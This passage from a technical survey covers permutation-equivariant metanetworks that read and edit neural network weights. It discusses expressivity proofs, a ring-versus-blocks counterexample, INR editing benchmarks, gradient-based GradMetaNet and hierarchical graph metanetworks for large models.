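The equivalent designs can approximate any continuous function-level prediction. The proof uses DWSNets, which can reproduce the input network's forward pass.

First, if two weight settings compute different functions, their outputs differ for at least one input x*. A DWSNet that reproduces the forward pass for x* therefore gives different outputs for the two settings. In the four-weight example with x* = 1, the setting (1, −1, 2, 3) outputs 2 and (1, −1, 3, 2) outputs 3. The metanetwork's own parameters can contain x*, so it does not need to receive x* as data.

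Second, two weight settings that no DWSNet can separate must compute the same function, so any target that depends only on the function has the same value for both.

Third, Pacini and colleagues had already proved that equivariant networks of this type can approximate any continuous target that takes equal values on any two inputs the networks cannot tell apart. The second step shows that function-level targets meet this condition.

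### Two wirings that message passing confuses

The same is not true of weight-level targets. Dayan, Eitan and Maron prove this with two small ReLU networks. Both have one input x, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. All biases are 0, and all weights leaving the input or entering the output are 1. The networks differ only in the weight matrix between the hidden layers. In the table, each row lists the weights from the first-layer neurons A1 to A4 to one second-layer neuron.

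| Receiving neuron | Ring | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| B2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| B3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| B4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Both networks compute the same function, 8·ReLU(x). Every first-layer neuron outputs ReLU(x). Every second-layer neuron adds two of these values and outputs 2·ReLU(x), and the final output is the sum of four of those.

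However, the two networks are wired differently. In the blocks network, A1 and A2 connect only to B1 and B2, and A3 and A4 connect only to B3 and B4, so it consists of two independent halves that each compute 4·ReLU(x). In the ring network, the connections form a single loop through all eight hidden neurons. The matrices also have different ranks. A matrix's rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the others. The blocks matrix has only two different rows, so its rank is 2. In the ring matrix, the first row minus the second plus the third equals the fourth, and the first three rows are independent, so its rank is 3. Reordering neurons cannot change a matrix's rank, so neither network is a reordered copy of the other.

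Message passing cannot tell the two networks apart. At the start, all the neurons in a hidden layer have the same features, since they share a bias of 0 and the marker for their layer. In each round, each of the four first-layer neurons in either network receives one message from the input and four from the second layer, two along weights of 1 and two along weights of 0, so their features remain identical. The same argument applies to the second layer. The edges between the hidden layers also stay in two groups of eight, one for each weight value. After any number of rounds, both graphs contain the same features in the same numbers, so every read-out gives the same result.

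No choice of parameters, amount of training data or size of metanetwork can change this. The same limit applies to DWSNets and NFNs, because the designs are equivalent. None of them can correctly predict the rank of the middle matrix for both networks, or determine whether a network consists of two independent parts.

An NFT can tell the two networks apart because its attention compares whole rows. With the simplest settings, the match between two rows is the number of connections they share. In the ring matrix, B1 shares two connections with itself, one each with B2 and B4, and none with B3. In the blocks matrix, it shares two with itself, two with B2 and none with the others. Attention turns these matches into averaging weights proportional to e², e and 1, and replaces each row with the weighted average of all the rows. The entries that were 1 become 0.73 in the ring matrix and 0.88 in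 the blocks matrix. A small MLP can then set everything below 0.8 to 0 and everything above 0.85 to 1. The average over all 33 weights and biases is then 8/33 for the ring and 16/33 for the blocks.

For the equivalent designs, the ability to separate networks lies between two extremes. They separate all networks with different functions and some with the same function, but not every pair with different wiring:

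| Pair of networks | Same function? | Reordered copies? | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2, 3) and (−1, 1, 3, 2) | yes | yes | no |
| (1, −1, 2, 3) and (10, −1, 0.2, 3) | yes | no | yes |
| ring and blocks | yes | no | no |
| (1, −1, 2, 3) and (1, −1, 3, 2) | no | no | yes |

The second pair is separable because the sum of the incoming weights is 0 for the original and 9 for the rescaled copy.

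### Sorting neurons by bias

The counterexample requires two neurons in the same hidden layer to have the same bias. Dayan, Eitan and Maron call a network with no such pair "in general position". For these networks, all the designs, including NFTs, can approximate every continuous permutation-invariant prediction, whether function-level or weight-level.

The proof uses the biases as name tags. A metanetwork can follow these steps:

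1. Give each hidden neuron a rank (here, its place in an ordering) by counting the neurons in its layer with a smaller bias.
2. Give each weight an address made up of its layer and the ranks of the two neurons it connects.
3. For each possible address, keep the weight with that address, set everything else to zero, and add up the results. The sum is the value of that weight.
4. Put these values in a list in a fixed order, and use an ordinary MLP to compute the target from the list.

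Suppose the hidden neurons of the four-weight network have biases of 0.5 and 0.1. Sorting by bias puts the second neuron first, so the list has incoming weights −1 and 1, biases 0.1 and 0.5, and outgoing weights 3 and 2. The reordered copy gives the same list, so the final MLP can compute anything from that list without breaking the symmetry.

Equal biases are a problem in step 1 because a rank jumps when two biases cross, and the metanetwork's layers can only approximate continuous functions. If the set K contains no ties, sufficiently small changes to the weights leave the ranks unchanged, so the ranks are continuous on K. But if two biases are very close, the metanetwork needs a very steep function to rank them.

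The same construction works for permutation-equivariant targets, such as choosing which weights to remove. Each weight receives the whole sorted list and its own address, so a shared MLP can compute the target for the sorted network and return the entry at that address. Without general position, this fails for the same reason as before. If a metanetwork could output the correct rank of the middle matrix at every weight, averaging those outputs would give an invariant metanetwork that predicts the rank, which the counterexample rules out. Function-level edits are also limited because the edited function may be too complex for a network of the original size.

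Distinct biases are enough to separate the ring from the blocks. Give the neurons in each hidden layer biases of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The two networks still compute the same function, because every second-layer neuron receives a positive total that ReLU leaves unchanged, and every first-layer neuron still contributes to two of them. Now let each second-layer neuron send its bias back along the weights of 1:

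| Network | Sum received by A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.08 |
| Blocks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.16 |

The sum of the squared weights does not depend on the order of the neurons, so an invariant metanetwork can use it to tell apart two networks that compute the same function but have different sums.

The theorems also hold if the neurons in each layer can be told apart by the total size of their incoming weights instead of their biases, which helps with networks that have no biases. Dayan, Eitan and Maron extend the results to GMNs that read transformers by using the total size of rows in the attention matrices. This extension covers permutations but not the general-linear symmetry of attention.

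For language models, Wolanowsky and colleagues prove a related result that covers a larger symmetry group. Under mild conditions on the ranks of the weight matrices, their construction gives two models the same graph, up to reordering of the nodes, exactly when a symmetry in that group relates their weights. The graph therefore loses only the differences between weights that these symmetries relate. Message passing may still miss some of the information in the graph, just as it fails to distinguish the ring from the blocks even though their graphs differ.

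### How often are trained networks in general position?

In theory, ties have probability zero if the biases vary continuously, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Dayan, Eitan and Maron checked for ties in the 60,000 INRs that Navon and colleagues had trained on MNIST images, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. For each layer, the team rounded the biases to 2^q evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest, where q is the number of bits.

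| Precision of the biases | INRs in general position (%) |
|---|---|
| Full | 100 |
| 16 bits | 97.98 |
| 12 bits | 72.66 |
| 8 bits | 0.62 |

The fall is about as steep as expected by chance. Each layer of 32 neurons has 496 pairs, so an INR with two such layers has 992 pairs that could tie. With 4,096 levels, evenly spread biases would produce about 0.24 ties per INR, and about 79% of the INRs would have none. With 256 levels, they would produce almost four ties per INR.

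Allowing other ways to tell neurons apart helps. At 8 bits, about 80% of the INRs had either distinct biases or distinct incoming weights by at least one of five measures of size. At 6 bits and below, a substantial share failed every test, although the INRs still drew recognisable digits. Dayan, Eitan and Maron therefore warn that metanetworks for heavily quantised models, whose weights are stored with only a few bits, may need more expressive designs.

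These percentages do not measure how often a metanetwork would fail, because general position is sufficient but not necessary. Two neurons with the same bias can still have different weights, and message passing can often use those to distinguish them. Failure requires more extensive ties among the parameters, as in the ring and the blocks. But the INRs are very narrow. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, so even 16-bit biases would almost certainly contain ties. The check supports the theorem for small networks at ordinary precision, but it does not show how much information a metanetwork would lose on wide or compressed models.

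### What can be represented and what training finds

Dayan, Eitan and Maron conclude in their ICML 2026 slides for *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* that symmetry "does not weaken" these models. In general position, that is true of what the models can represent. Their theorems do not cover what the models will learn from a finite model zoo, which they leave to future work.

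An ordinary MLP that reads the flat list of weights is also a universal approximator, yet in the experiments of Navon and colleagues it classified only 17.6% of MNIST INRs correctly. Equivariant designs did much better in the results that *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) collects from earlier papers on the same classification tasks. On MNIST, NFN-HNP reached 79.1% and DWSNets 85.7%. Their layers are equivalent, so expressive power cannot explain the gap, which must come from how the researchers built and trained the metanetworks. On Fashion-MNIST, the order was reversed, with 68.9% for NFN-HNP and 67.1% for DWSNets.

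Kozyra and Bronstein also present a new permutation-equivariant design, which reached 98.2% on MNIST and 85.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The older designs can already approximate every continuous permutation-invariant target on networks in general position, and the MNIST INRs are in general position. Greater expressive power therefore cannot explain the new design's higher score on them, so the new design must learn a better rule from the same amount of data.

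Training is also unlikely to find the construction used in the proof. For an MNIST INR, the construction collects all 1,185 weights and biases into a sorted list at every position, then passes the list to an ordinary MLP. Training that MLP would be much the same problem as training the MLP with aligned inputs, which Navon and colleagues found to be far less accurate than a DWSNet. The proof also requires only a few of the terms in a DWSNet layer, such as sums over the biases and over the whole network. The other terms add no expressive power in general position, but they may make useful rules easier to learn.

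### What this means for interpretation

Invariance and equivariance stop an interpretation from depending on the arbitrary order of the neurons, but they do not guarantee that it is correct.

Ma and colleagues note that when the target is function-level, a metanetwork should ignore every change that leaves the function intact. Such a metanetwork cannot answer questions about mechanism, because it has to give the same answer for the ring and the blocks, although only one of them consists of two independent parts. A permutation-equivariant metanetwork can preserve this difference if the neurons are distinguishable. But if its training target depends only on the function, training does not reward preserving the difference, and high accuracy would not show that the metanetwork's internal features describe the mechanism.

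A target that depends on the mechanism needs labels. For the ring and the blocks, a short program can produce the labels by computing a matrix's rank or finding separate groups of neurons, so no metanetwork is needed. Labels for more interesting properties, such as which algorithm a network uses, have to come from people who analyse trained networks or from networks built to use a known algorithm. The expressivity theorems apply to any continuous labelling rule that respects permutations, so a metanetwork can represent either of two such rules even if they contradict each other.

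Such disagreement can arise even for a single weight setting. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm inside a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether its usual criteria lead to a unique explanation. One of their examples is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered.

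One strategy was to look for a circuit, a part of the network that computes XOR by itself, and then work out which logical operation each neuron could represent. The other was to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that act as its intermediate steps. To test a match, researchers changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then checked whether both produced the same output.

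Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. In the second strategy, the team tried only two candidate algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places. These explanations all fit the same trained weights, so fixing the order of the neurons does not help choose between them. The result comes from very small networks and logical functions, and checking every candidate in a large model is not feasible, so the result does not establish how much ambiguity remains in large models.

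A metanetwork trained to output explanations would therefore learn whichever convention its labels followed. It might apply that convention to every reordered copy, which could make one of several valid explanations look like the only one. Equivariance also prevents a metanetwork from choosing between two neurons with identical biases and identical incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping them leaves the weight list unchanged, so the metanetwork must give both the same label. It cannot mark a circuit that includes only one of them, even if that circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

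Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to the ambiguity. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets them control it, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. They have to make this choice before training a metanetwork, because it determines which labels count as correct.

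## Editing weights in one pass

A metanetwork that explains other networks needs labels, and experts can disagree about which are correct. Training a metanetwork to edit networks avoids this problem, because researchers can run each edited network and measure how closely its behaviour matches what they wanted.

An editor has to return a value for every weight and bias. The editors described here mostly output a change to each weight instead of a new weight. If v stands for the original weights and Δ(v) for the metanetwork's output, the edited weights are

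v′ = v + s·Δ(v),

where s is a learned scale. Kuipers and colleagues start s at 0.01, so their editor barely alters its input when training begins.

The change has to move with the neurons, as in the earlier edit that doubles the four-weight network's response to positive x:

| Input weights | Change | Edited weights | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2, 3), original | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 4, 3) | 4 | 3 |
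| (−1, 1, 3, 2), neurons swapped | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (−1, 1, 3, 4) | 4 | 3 |
| (−1, 1, 3, 2), neurons swapped | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1, 5, 2) | 2 | 5 |

In the last row, the change stays in its old position and strengthens the wrong neuron. This cannot happen with an equivariant metanetwork. If Δ(g·v) = g·Δ(v) for a reordering g, then g·v + s·Δ(g·v) = g·(v + s·Δ(v)), so the edited copy is a reordering of the edited original.

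Equivariance matters when one editor has to serve many separately trained networks, but an editor for one fixed model does not need it. Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) note in *GradMetaNet* that earlier methods for editing facts in language models work with the gradients of a single pretrained model, whose neurons always come in the same order.

### Thickening a digit

In the standard editing benchmark, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, a metanetwork edits the weights of an INR that stores a handwritten digit so that the INR draws the same digit with thicker strokes. The input networks are the MNIST INRs of Navon and colleagues. The target image comes from dilation, which replaces each pixel with the brightest pixel in the 3 × 3 block around it.

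Each training step works as follows:

1. The metanetwork reads an INR's weights and outputs edited weights.
2. A program runs the edited INR at all 784 pixel positions to draw its image.
3. The loss is the mean squared error (MSE) between this image and the thickened digit.
4. The gradient of the loss passes back through the edited INR to the metanetwork, whose parameters are the only ones that training adjusts.

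Nobody supplies the correct edited weights. The metanetwork can choose any weights that draw the right picture, which makes this a function-level target.

The table gives errors on test INRs, mostly as collected in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*. Some editors receive probes or gradients in addition to the weights. Probes are the INR's neuron values at 64 learned inputs, and the gradients come from comparing the INR with the target image.

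| Editor | Extra information | MSE (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| NFT | none | 5.10 |
| NFN-NP | none | 2.55 |
| DWSNet | none | 2.29 |
| NG-GNN | 64 probes | 2.06 |
| GMN | none | 1.96 |
| ScaleGMN-B | none | 1.89 |
| NG-T | 64 probes | 1.75 |
| ScaleGMN-B with GradMetaNet++ | gradients at 64 points | 1.60 |
| DWSNet with eight output networks | none | 1.36 |
| GMN with eight output networks | none | 1.06 |

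The MSE falls by a factor of almost five from the first row to the last, so the typical error per pixel falls by slightly more than half. Small gaps in the middle of the table mean little. ScaleGMN-B, for example, had an error of 1.89 in its original experiments but 1.99 when Gelberg and colleagues trained it.

The NFT has by far the highest error, although it can distinguish some networks that the other designs cannot. Editors on this task therefore do not seem to be limited by how well they distinguish input networks. The two largest recent improvements came from giving the editor gradients and letting it output more than one network.

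### GradMetaNet: reading gradients as well as weights

GradMetaNet is an equivariant metanetwork that takes gradients as input because they indicate which weight changes would reduce the loss. It differs from earlier designs in two ways.

GradMetaNet takes as input a separate gradient for each data point instead of their average. Suppose two data points give a weight the gradients 3 and −3. Their average is 0, the same as if both gradients were 0, but the average of their squares is 9 instead of 0. For suitable losses, the average square measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight. Gelberg and colleagues prove that several useful quantities, including some scores for choosing which weights to remove, cannot be recovered from the average gradient.

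GradMetaNet also stores each gradient in compressed form. For a single data point, the gradient of a weight is the product of two numbers: the output a of the neuron that sends the signal, and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the total input of the neuron that receives it. For a whole layer,

gradient of W_l = g_l · a_{l−1}ᵀ.

In the four-weight network at x = 1, the hidden neurons output 1 and 0, and the network outputs 2. If the target is 4 and the loss is the squared error, the gradient g at the output is 2·(2 − 4) = −4. Multiplying g by each hidden neuron's output gives the gradients of the outgoing weights, −4 and 0. For a layer that connects 32 neurons to 32 others, storing the 32 input neurons' outputs and the 32 values of g takes 64 numbers per data point, instead of 1,024 for the full set of weight gradients.

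The compressed format also simplifies the symmetry. Each number belongs to one neuron and one data point, so the numbers form a table whose rows and columns can each be reordered. GradMetaNet can therefore use the four-term layer that Hartford and colleagues derived for a single matrix, with added codes that identify each layer and each input and output neuron. It then sums over the data points, processes the neuron features further, and computes a result for each weight from the features of the two neurons that the weight connects. A variant, GradMetaNet++, replaces the sums with attention.

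For INR editing, an ordinary weight-space metanetwork takes the results as extra features. The next table compares this with using weights alone and with adding probes. The second task is to raise the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Input | GMN, digits (×10⁻²) | ScaleGMN-B, digits (×10⁻²) | GMN, photographs (×10⁻³) | ScaleGMN-B, photographs (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1.96 | 1.99 | 5.09 | 5.23 |
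| With probes | 1.85 | 1.92 | 3.81 | 3.87 |
| With GradMetaNet | 1.70 | 1.70 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| With GradMetaNet++ | 1.71 | 1.60 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

The comparison favours gradients because they contain information about the target image. Gelberg and colleagues compute them from the squared error between the INR and the edited target image at 64 points. At each point, the value of g at the output is proportional to the difference between the INR's current output and the desired one. To edit a new INR this way, a user would have to know what the edited image should look like at those points. Probes require only the original INR, and an editor that reads only weights has to infer the whole edited image.

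The objection to using gradients doesn't apply when the metanetwork is a learned optimiser, since any optimiser may use the gradients of the training loss. Gelberg and colleagues added GradMetaNet to a universal neural functional and trained it to optimise a small language model with two transformer blocks. The resulting optimiser reached Adam's best test loss in about 55% as many steps as Adam. But it ran at 66 steps per second compared with Adam's 108, so it saved only about 10% of the time, not counting the time spent training the optimiser itself.

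### Why one output network may be too small

An editor usually returns a network with the same architecture as its input. Dayan, Eitan and Maron show that this limits which edits are possible, however good the metanetwork is. For an edit, the target Ψ turns one function into another. A metanetwork Φ approximates it on a set K of weight settings if the edited weights compute nearly the right function:

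|Ψ(f_v)(x) − f_{Φ(v)}(x)| < ε for every v in K and every input x in a bounded region.

Dayan, Eitan and Maron prove that for every fixed ReLU architecture, some natural, continuous edits cannot be approximated in this sense. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and its size limits the number of pieces, but some edits need more pieces than the original network can produce. One example is zooming out, which shrinks the existing picture and adds new scenery around it.

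For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is V-shaped with one kink at 0. Suppose an edit zooms out by a factor of two between x = −1 and x = 1 and fills the new space with mirror images of the V. The result is M-shaped, with kinks at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Each hidden neuron contributes at most one kink, so two neurons cannot compute the M with any weights and biases.

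Two such networks can compute it together. Let

A(x) = 4·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−x) and B(x) = −8·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 8·ReLU(−x − 0.5).

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A second theorem states that the limit disappears when the architecture is large enough. For any continuous edit, any tolerance and a suitable bounded collection of functions, there is an architecture size beyond which equivariant metanetworks can approximate the edit, provided that the input networks are in general position. The proof has three steps:

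1. Choose a finite list of reference functions so that every possible edited function is close to at least one of them. Each edited function is then approximately a weighted average of nearby references. A large network can hold all the reference networks side by side and store the averaging weights in its last layer.
2. Sort the input network's neurons by bias before computing the edit and restore their order afterwards, which makes the procedure equivariant.
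3. Apply the earlier result that equivariant metanetworks can approximate any continuous equivariant map in general position.

The method that Dayan, Eitan and Maron derive from this theorem is called output capacity expansion. The metanetwork outputs k networks with the original architecture, v₁ to v_k, and the edited function is their average:

f(x) = (1/k)·(f_{v₁}(x) + … + f_{v_k}(x)).

The metanetwork already computes several channels for each weight, so this only requires it to output k channels at the end instead of one. To keep the comparison fair, the team narrowed the metanetwork's inner layers so that it never had more parameters than the version with one output.

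| Output networks | DWSNet, MSE (×10⁻²) | GMN, MSE (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.36 | 1.06 |

The error fell with every increase in k. With eight outputs, the GMN's error was 34% lower than the best earlier result, even though the earlier method used gradients from the target image. The three training runs with eight outputs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the improvement from four outputs to eight is less certain than the overall trend.

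The theorem explains these gains less well than it might appear to. The impossibility proof covers ReLU networks and the INRs use sine activations, though Dayan, Eitan and Maron expect the argument to carry over. The second theorem also enlarges both the input and the output network, whereas the experiment enlarges only the output. Most importantly, a thick digit is not obviously harder to store than a thin one. If a single INR of the original size could learn the thick digits accurately from the images, capacity would not be the main obstacle. The gain might then come from averaging several imperfect answers, which often cancels part of their errors. Training INRs of that size directly on the thick digits would help decide between the two explanations.

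The result is also larger than the original network. Eight INRs have about 9,500 weights and biases instead of 1,185, and drawing the picture takes about eight times as much computation.

### Repairing pruned classifiers

Pruning compresses a network by setting many of its weights to zero, which usually lowers its accuracy. In November 2026, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained a graph metanetwork to compensate by adjusting the remaining weights. The input networks were ResNet-18 image classifiers, which have roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as the INRs. The metanetwork combines information about individual weights with information about whole layers and blocks.

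A simple rule first removes the smallest weights. The metanetwork doesn't choose which weights to remove, because keeping or removing a weight is an all-or-nothing decision that gives no useful gradient. It then edits the remaining weights in one pass. Training minimises a statistical distance between the original classifier's outputs and those of the pruned and edited one, so it needs images but no labels.

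The team compared the edit with ordinary fine-tuning on 1,200 test networks, using the same removed weights and the same objective.

| Weights kept | Fine-tuning steps needed to match the edit | Benefit of starting from the edit after 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 10 | none |
| 50% | about 50 | none |
| 20% | about 200 | half the loss of accuracy |

Ten steps of fine-tuning take little compute, so the edit saves little when pruning is mild. It is more useful when only 20% of the weights remain, because the benefit lasts through further training. Training the metanetwork also takes compute, so the edit is worthwhile only for someone who has to prune many similar networks.

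This kind of training is unsupervised, meaning it needs no examples of correctly edited networks. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), by the same team, had already applied unsupervised editing to a different goal, making a network comply with a stated requirement.

### Fine-tuning and forecasting

In October 2025, Kuipers and colleagues used ScaleGMN-B to edit small classifiers in one step, aiming to replace fine-tuning altogether. They tested the method on new classifiers and new images. For tanh CNNs, the edit took 0.055 seconds and gave an average accuracy of 50.3%. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic form of ordinary training, reached 44.5% after 150 passes through the training images, which took about six minutes per network. For ReLU CNNs, the edit's lead was smaller, at 54.3% against 53.2%. For tanh MLPs, the edit reached 35.4%, about the same as SGD after 25 passes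 and below the 36.7% that SGD reached after 150.

The timings exclude the time spent training the metanetwork on thousands of classifiers. SGD was also still improving when the comparison ended. Because all the classifiers of each type shared one task and one architecture, the metanetwork may have learned to replace each one's weights with a generally good solution instead of correcting its particular faults. Aligning the edited networks' neurons and then comparing the networks would show whether they had become more alike.

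A second version of the experiment also rewarded small weights. The loss was

λ·(sum of the absolute values of the edited weights) + classification loss,

where λ sets the importance of small weights. The next table compares the edit with 150 passes of SGD on the same loss. "Shrinkage" is the reduction in the sum of the absolute weights.

| Classifiers | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after edit (%) | Shrinkage from edit (%) | Accuracy after SGD (%) | Shrinkage from SGD (%) |
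|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh CNNs | 37.9 | 37.4 | 87.6 | 41.6 | 70.9 |
| ReLU CNNs | 44.7 | 42.4 | 85.8 | 45.4 | 75.2 |
| Tanh MLPs | 34.5 | 32.7 | 85.2 | 38.6 | 55.2 |

The edit beat SGD on combined loss for both types of CNN and tied with it for the MLPs. But it reduced the loss mainly by shrinking the weights, and it lowered average accuracy in all three cases, while SGD raised accuracy.

Weight forecasting, the method from *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, tolerates errors better because ordinary training continues after every edit and can correct a poor prediction. It has also been used on larger models than the other editors have. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, the forecaster was trained on networks of up to about 1.6 million parameters and then worked on a language model with about 111 million. At that size, it had to sample 5%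 of the graph's edges, and each prediction took more than ten seconds.

### Side effects and explanations

A side effect is a change in behaviour that the edit was not meant to cause. For the digits, the loss covers most of the places where a side effect could appear, because it is computed at every pixel. It does not cover the values between pixels, which an INR also defines.

Classifiers accept far more inputs than anyone can test, so a low loss is weaker evidence. The main results for the pruning and fine-tuning edits cover accuracy, loss, weight size and running time, with no separate test for side effects. Accuracy can stay the same while a network starts to make different mistakes. The pruning objective gives more protection than accuracy would because it compares the classifier's full outputs with the original ones, but only on ordinary held-out images. It would not directly reward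 the metanetwork for keeping or removing a backdoor in the classifier.

Some tests for side effects would be easy to add. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues have already measured how well each of their original ResNet-18 networks classifies corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Repeating the measurement after the edit would show whether the repaired networks had become more fragile. Such a test would matter most for edits meant to enforce a requirement, because a regulator would want to know what else had changed.

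None of the editors described here outputs an explanation of its edit. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives an exact list of the changes, but for a ResNet-18 the list can contain millions of numbers and is no easier to interpret than the original weights. The changes may also be arbitrary, since many different weight settings produce the same thick digit. To find out which changes matter, researchers could restore the original weights one group at a time and check when the stroke becomes thin again, but this is an ordinary interpretability method that doesn't use the metanetwork.

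## Larger input networks

A flat graph metanetwork works only on the graph of individual neurons and weights, and it must store features for every edge in every round of messages. The INRs in most experiments have about a thousand weights, so this takes little memory. A small vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier built from attention layers, has about 21 million parameters, and its graph has 19.8 million edges. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained a flat graph metanetwork on such ViTs, one round used about 52 of the 64 GB on their graphics processor, so a second did not fit. The most distant nodes in a ViT's graph are 27 edges apart, so one round cannot carry information between them.

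Memory runs short mainly during training, because a GMN has to keep the features from every round to compute gradients. Once trained, it can discard each round's features after computing the next. Researchers have reduced memory use by shrinking the graph, by training on narrow networks and then applying the metanetwork to wide ones, and by running the input network instead of reading its weights.

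### Pooling neurons into heads, layers and blocks

The hierarchical graph metanetwork (H-GMN), which Kalogeropoulos and colleagues presented in November 2026, shrinks the graph. It normally runs one round of messages on the full graph, then merges all the neurons in a layer into one node and all the weights between two layers into one edge. The remaining rounds run on this much smaller graph. Some versions merge the nodes again, for example into the residual blocks of a ResNet.

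| Graph | ResNet-18 | ViT with 21 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10,125 nodes, 1,405,184 edges | 46,951 nodes, 19,817,472 edges |
| Attention heads | none | 208 nodes, 363 edges |
| Layers | 43 nodes, 50 edges | 88 nodes, 123 edges |
| Residual blocks | 10 nodes, 9 edges | not used |

The architecture determines which nodes merge, so the metanetwork does not have to learn the grouping. If g(v) is the group that node v belongs to, the features of the merged node u are

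h(u) = ρ(features of all v with g(v) = u),

where ρ takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the group and passes them through small MLPs. Edges merge in the same way.

The round of messages before the first merge can preserve information about how the neurons connect. In the four-weight network (1, −1, 2, 3), merging A and B immediately would leave two edges, one summarising the weights 1 and −1 and the other summarising 2 and 3. The network (1, −1, 3, 2) computes a different function but would give the same summaries, as it does for StatNN. A round before the merge can give each hidden node the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. These products are 2 and −3 for the first network, with a mean of −0.5, and 3 and −2 for the second, with a mean of 0.5.

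StatNN and the flat GMN are the two extremes of this design. An H-GMN is essentially StatNN if it runs no rounds of message passing, pools with fixed statistics and passes them to a predictor, and it is a flat GMN if it never merges nodes.

To edit a network, the H-GMN has to reverse the pooling by copying each merged node's features back to the neurons in its group and combining them with features saved from before the merge. Without the saved features, every neuron in a layer would receive the same information, and the edit could not distinguish between them.

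### Which symmetries survive the pooling

Pooling a whole layer gives the same result for any order of its neurons. For an MLP or a CNN, this removes all the permutation symmetries, so the later steps can use any architecture without making the prediction depend on neuron order. The ResNet version uses this freedom to join the features of the layers in each residual block into one list.

An attention layer has two kinds of permutation symmetry. Its heads run in parallel and add their results, so they can come in any order. The neurons within each head can also be reordered. Pooling each head into one node removes the symmetry within the heads, but not the symmetry between them. The rounds on the graph of heads must therefore be equivariant to the order of the heads until another merge combines them into a layer.

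The graph also has to keep matching query and key weights together. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector by multiplying them position by position and adding the products. Reordering the positions leaves the sum unchanged only if both vectors are reordered in the same way. The H-GMN therefore uses one node for each position, and each edge into that node carries both a query weight and a key weight.

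This construction covers permutations but not the general-linear symmetry of attention. Scale-invariant pooling functions could extend it to rescaling, but Kalogeropoulos and colleagues have not tested this.

### How much pooling saves

Take an MLP with L layers of width d, which has about Ld² weights. A flat GMN that runs K rounds with w features per edge needs memory proportional to

L·d²·K·w.

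An H-GMN that runs k₁ rounds on the full graph with w₁ features, and k₂ rounds on the layer graph with w₂ features, needs memory proportional to

L·d²·(k₁ + 1)·w₁ + L·k₂·w₂.

The extra 1 accounts for the pooling step. Running time follows the same formulas with w, w₁ and w₂ squared.

Suppose the input network has 12 layers of width 1,000, and both metanetworks use 50 features throughout. A flat GMN stores about 7.2 billion numbers over 12 rounds. An H-GMN that runs one round on the full graph and then 12 on the layer graph stores about 1.2 billion, a sixth as many. Each additional round adds 600 million numbers to the flat GMN and 600 to the H-GMN.

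Measurements follow this pattern. On ResNet-18 networks, the flat GMN ran out of memory after three rounds, while the H-GMN's memory use stayed nearly constant up to 17. Most of the remaining memory use comes from the single round on the full graph. A lighter version replaces that round with a row-column layer, adapted from the four-term layer that Hartford and colleagues derived for a single matrix. The row-column layer updates each weight using the averages of its row, its column and its whole matrix, along with features of the two neurons it connects. On the ViTs, this version reduced training memory to about 13 GB, and it was the only one that could process a ViT with 86 million parameters on one graphics processor.

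Even with pooling, the computation still depends on the size of the input network, because the first round and the first merge must process every weight. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that handling networks with billions of parameters will require further improvements.

### Predicting accuracy and robustness

The team built several new model zoos to test the H-GMN. One has 1,600 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with varied learning rates and weight penalties. Another has 728 ViTs fine-tuned from five pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. The experiments used five checkpoints from each training run and kept them in the same data split. Another zoo contains ViTs of different sizes.

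SANE, one of the baselines, has no built-in symmetry. It cuts the weight matrices into pieces called tokens, trains a transformer to compress and rebuild them, then predicts the network's properties from the compressed version. The table gives Kendall's τ for accuracy prediction.

| Predictor | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | ResNet-18, all training data | ViTs, CIFAR-100 | ViTs of varying size |
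|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
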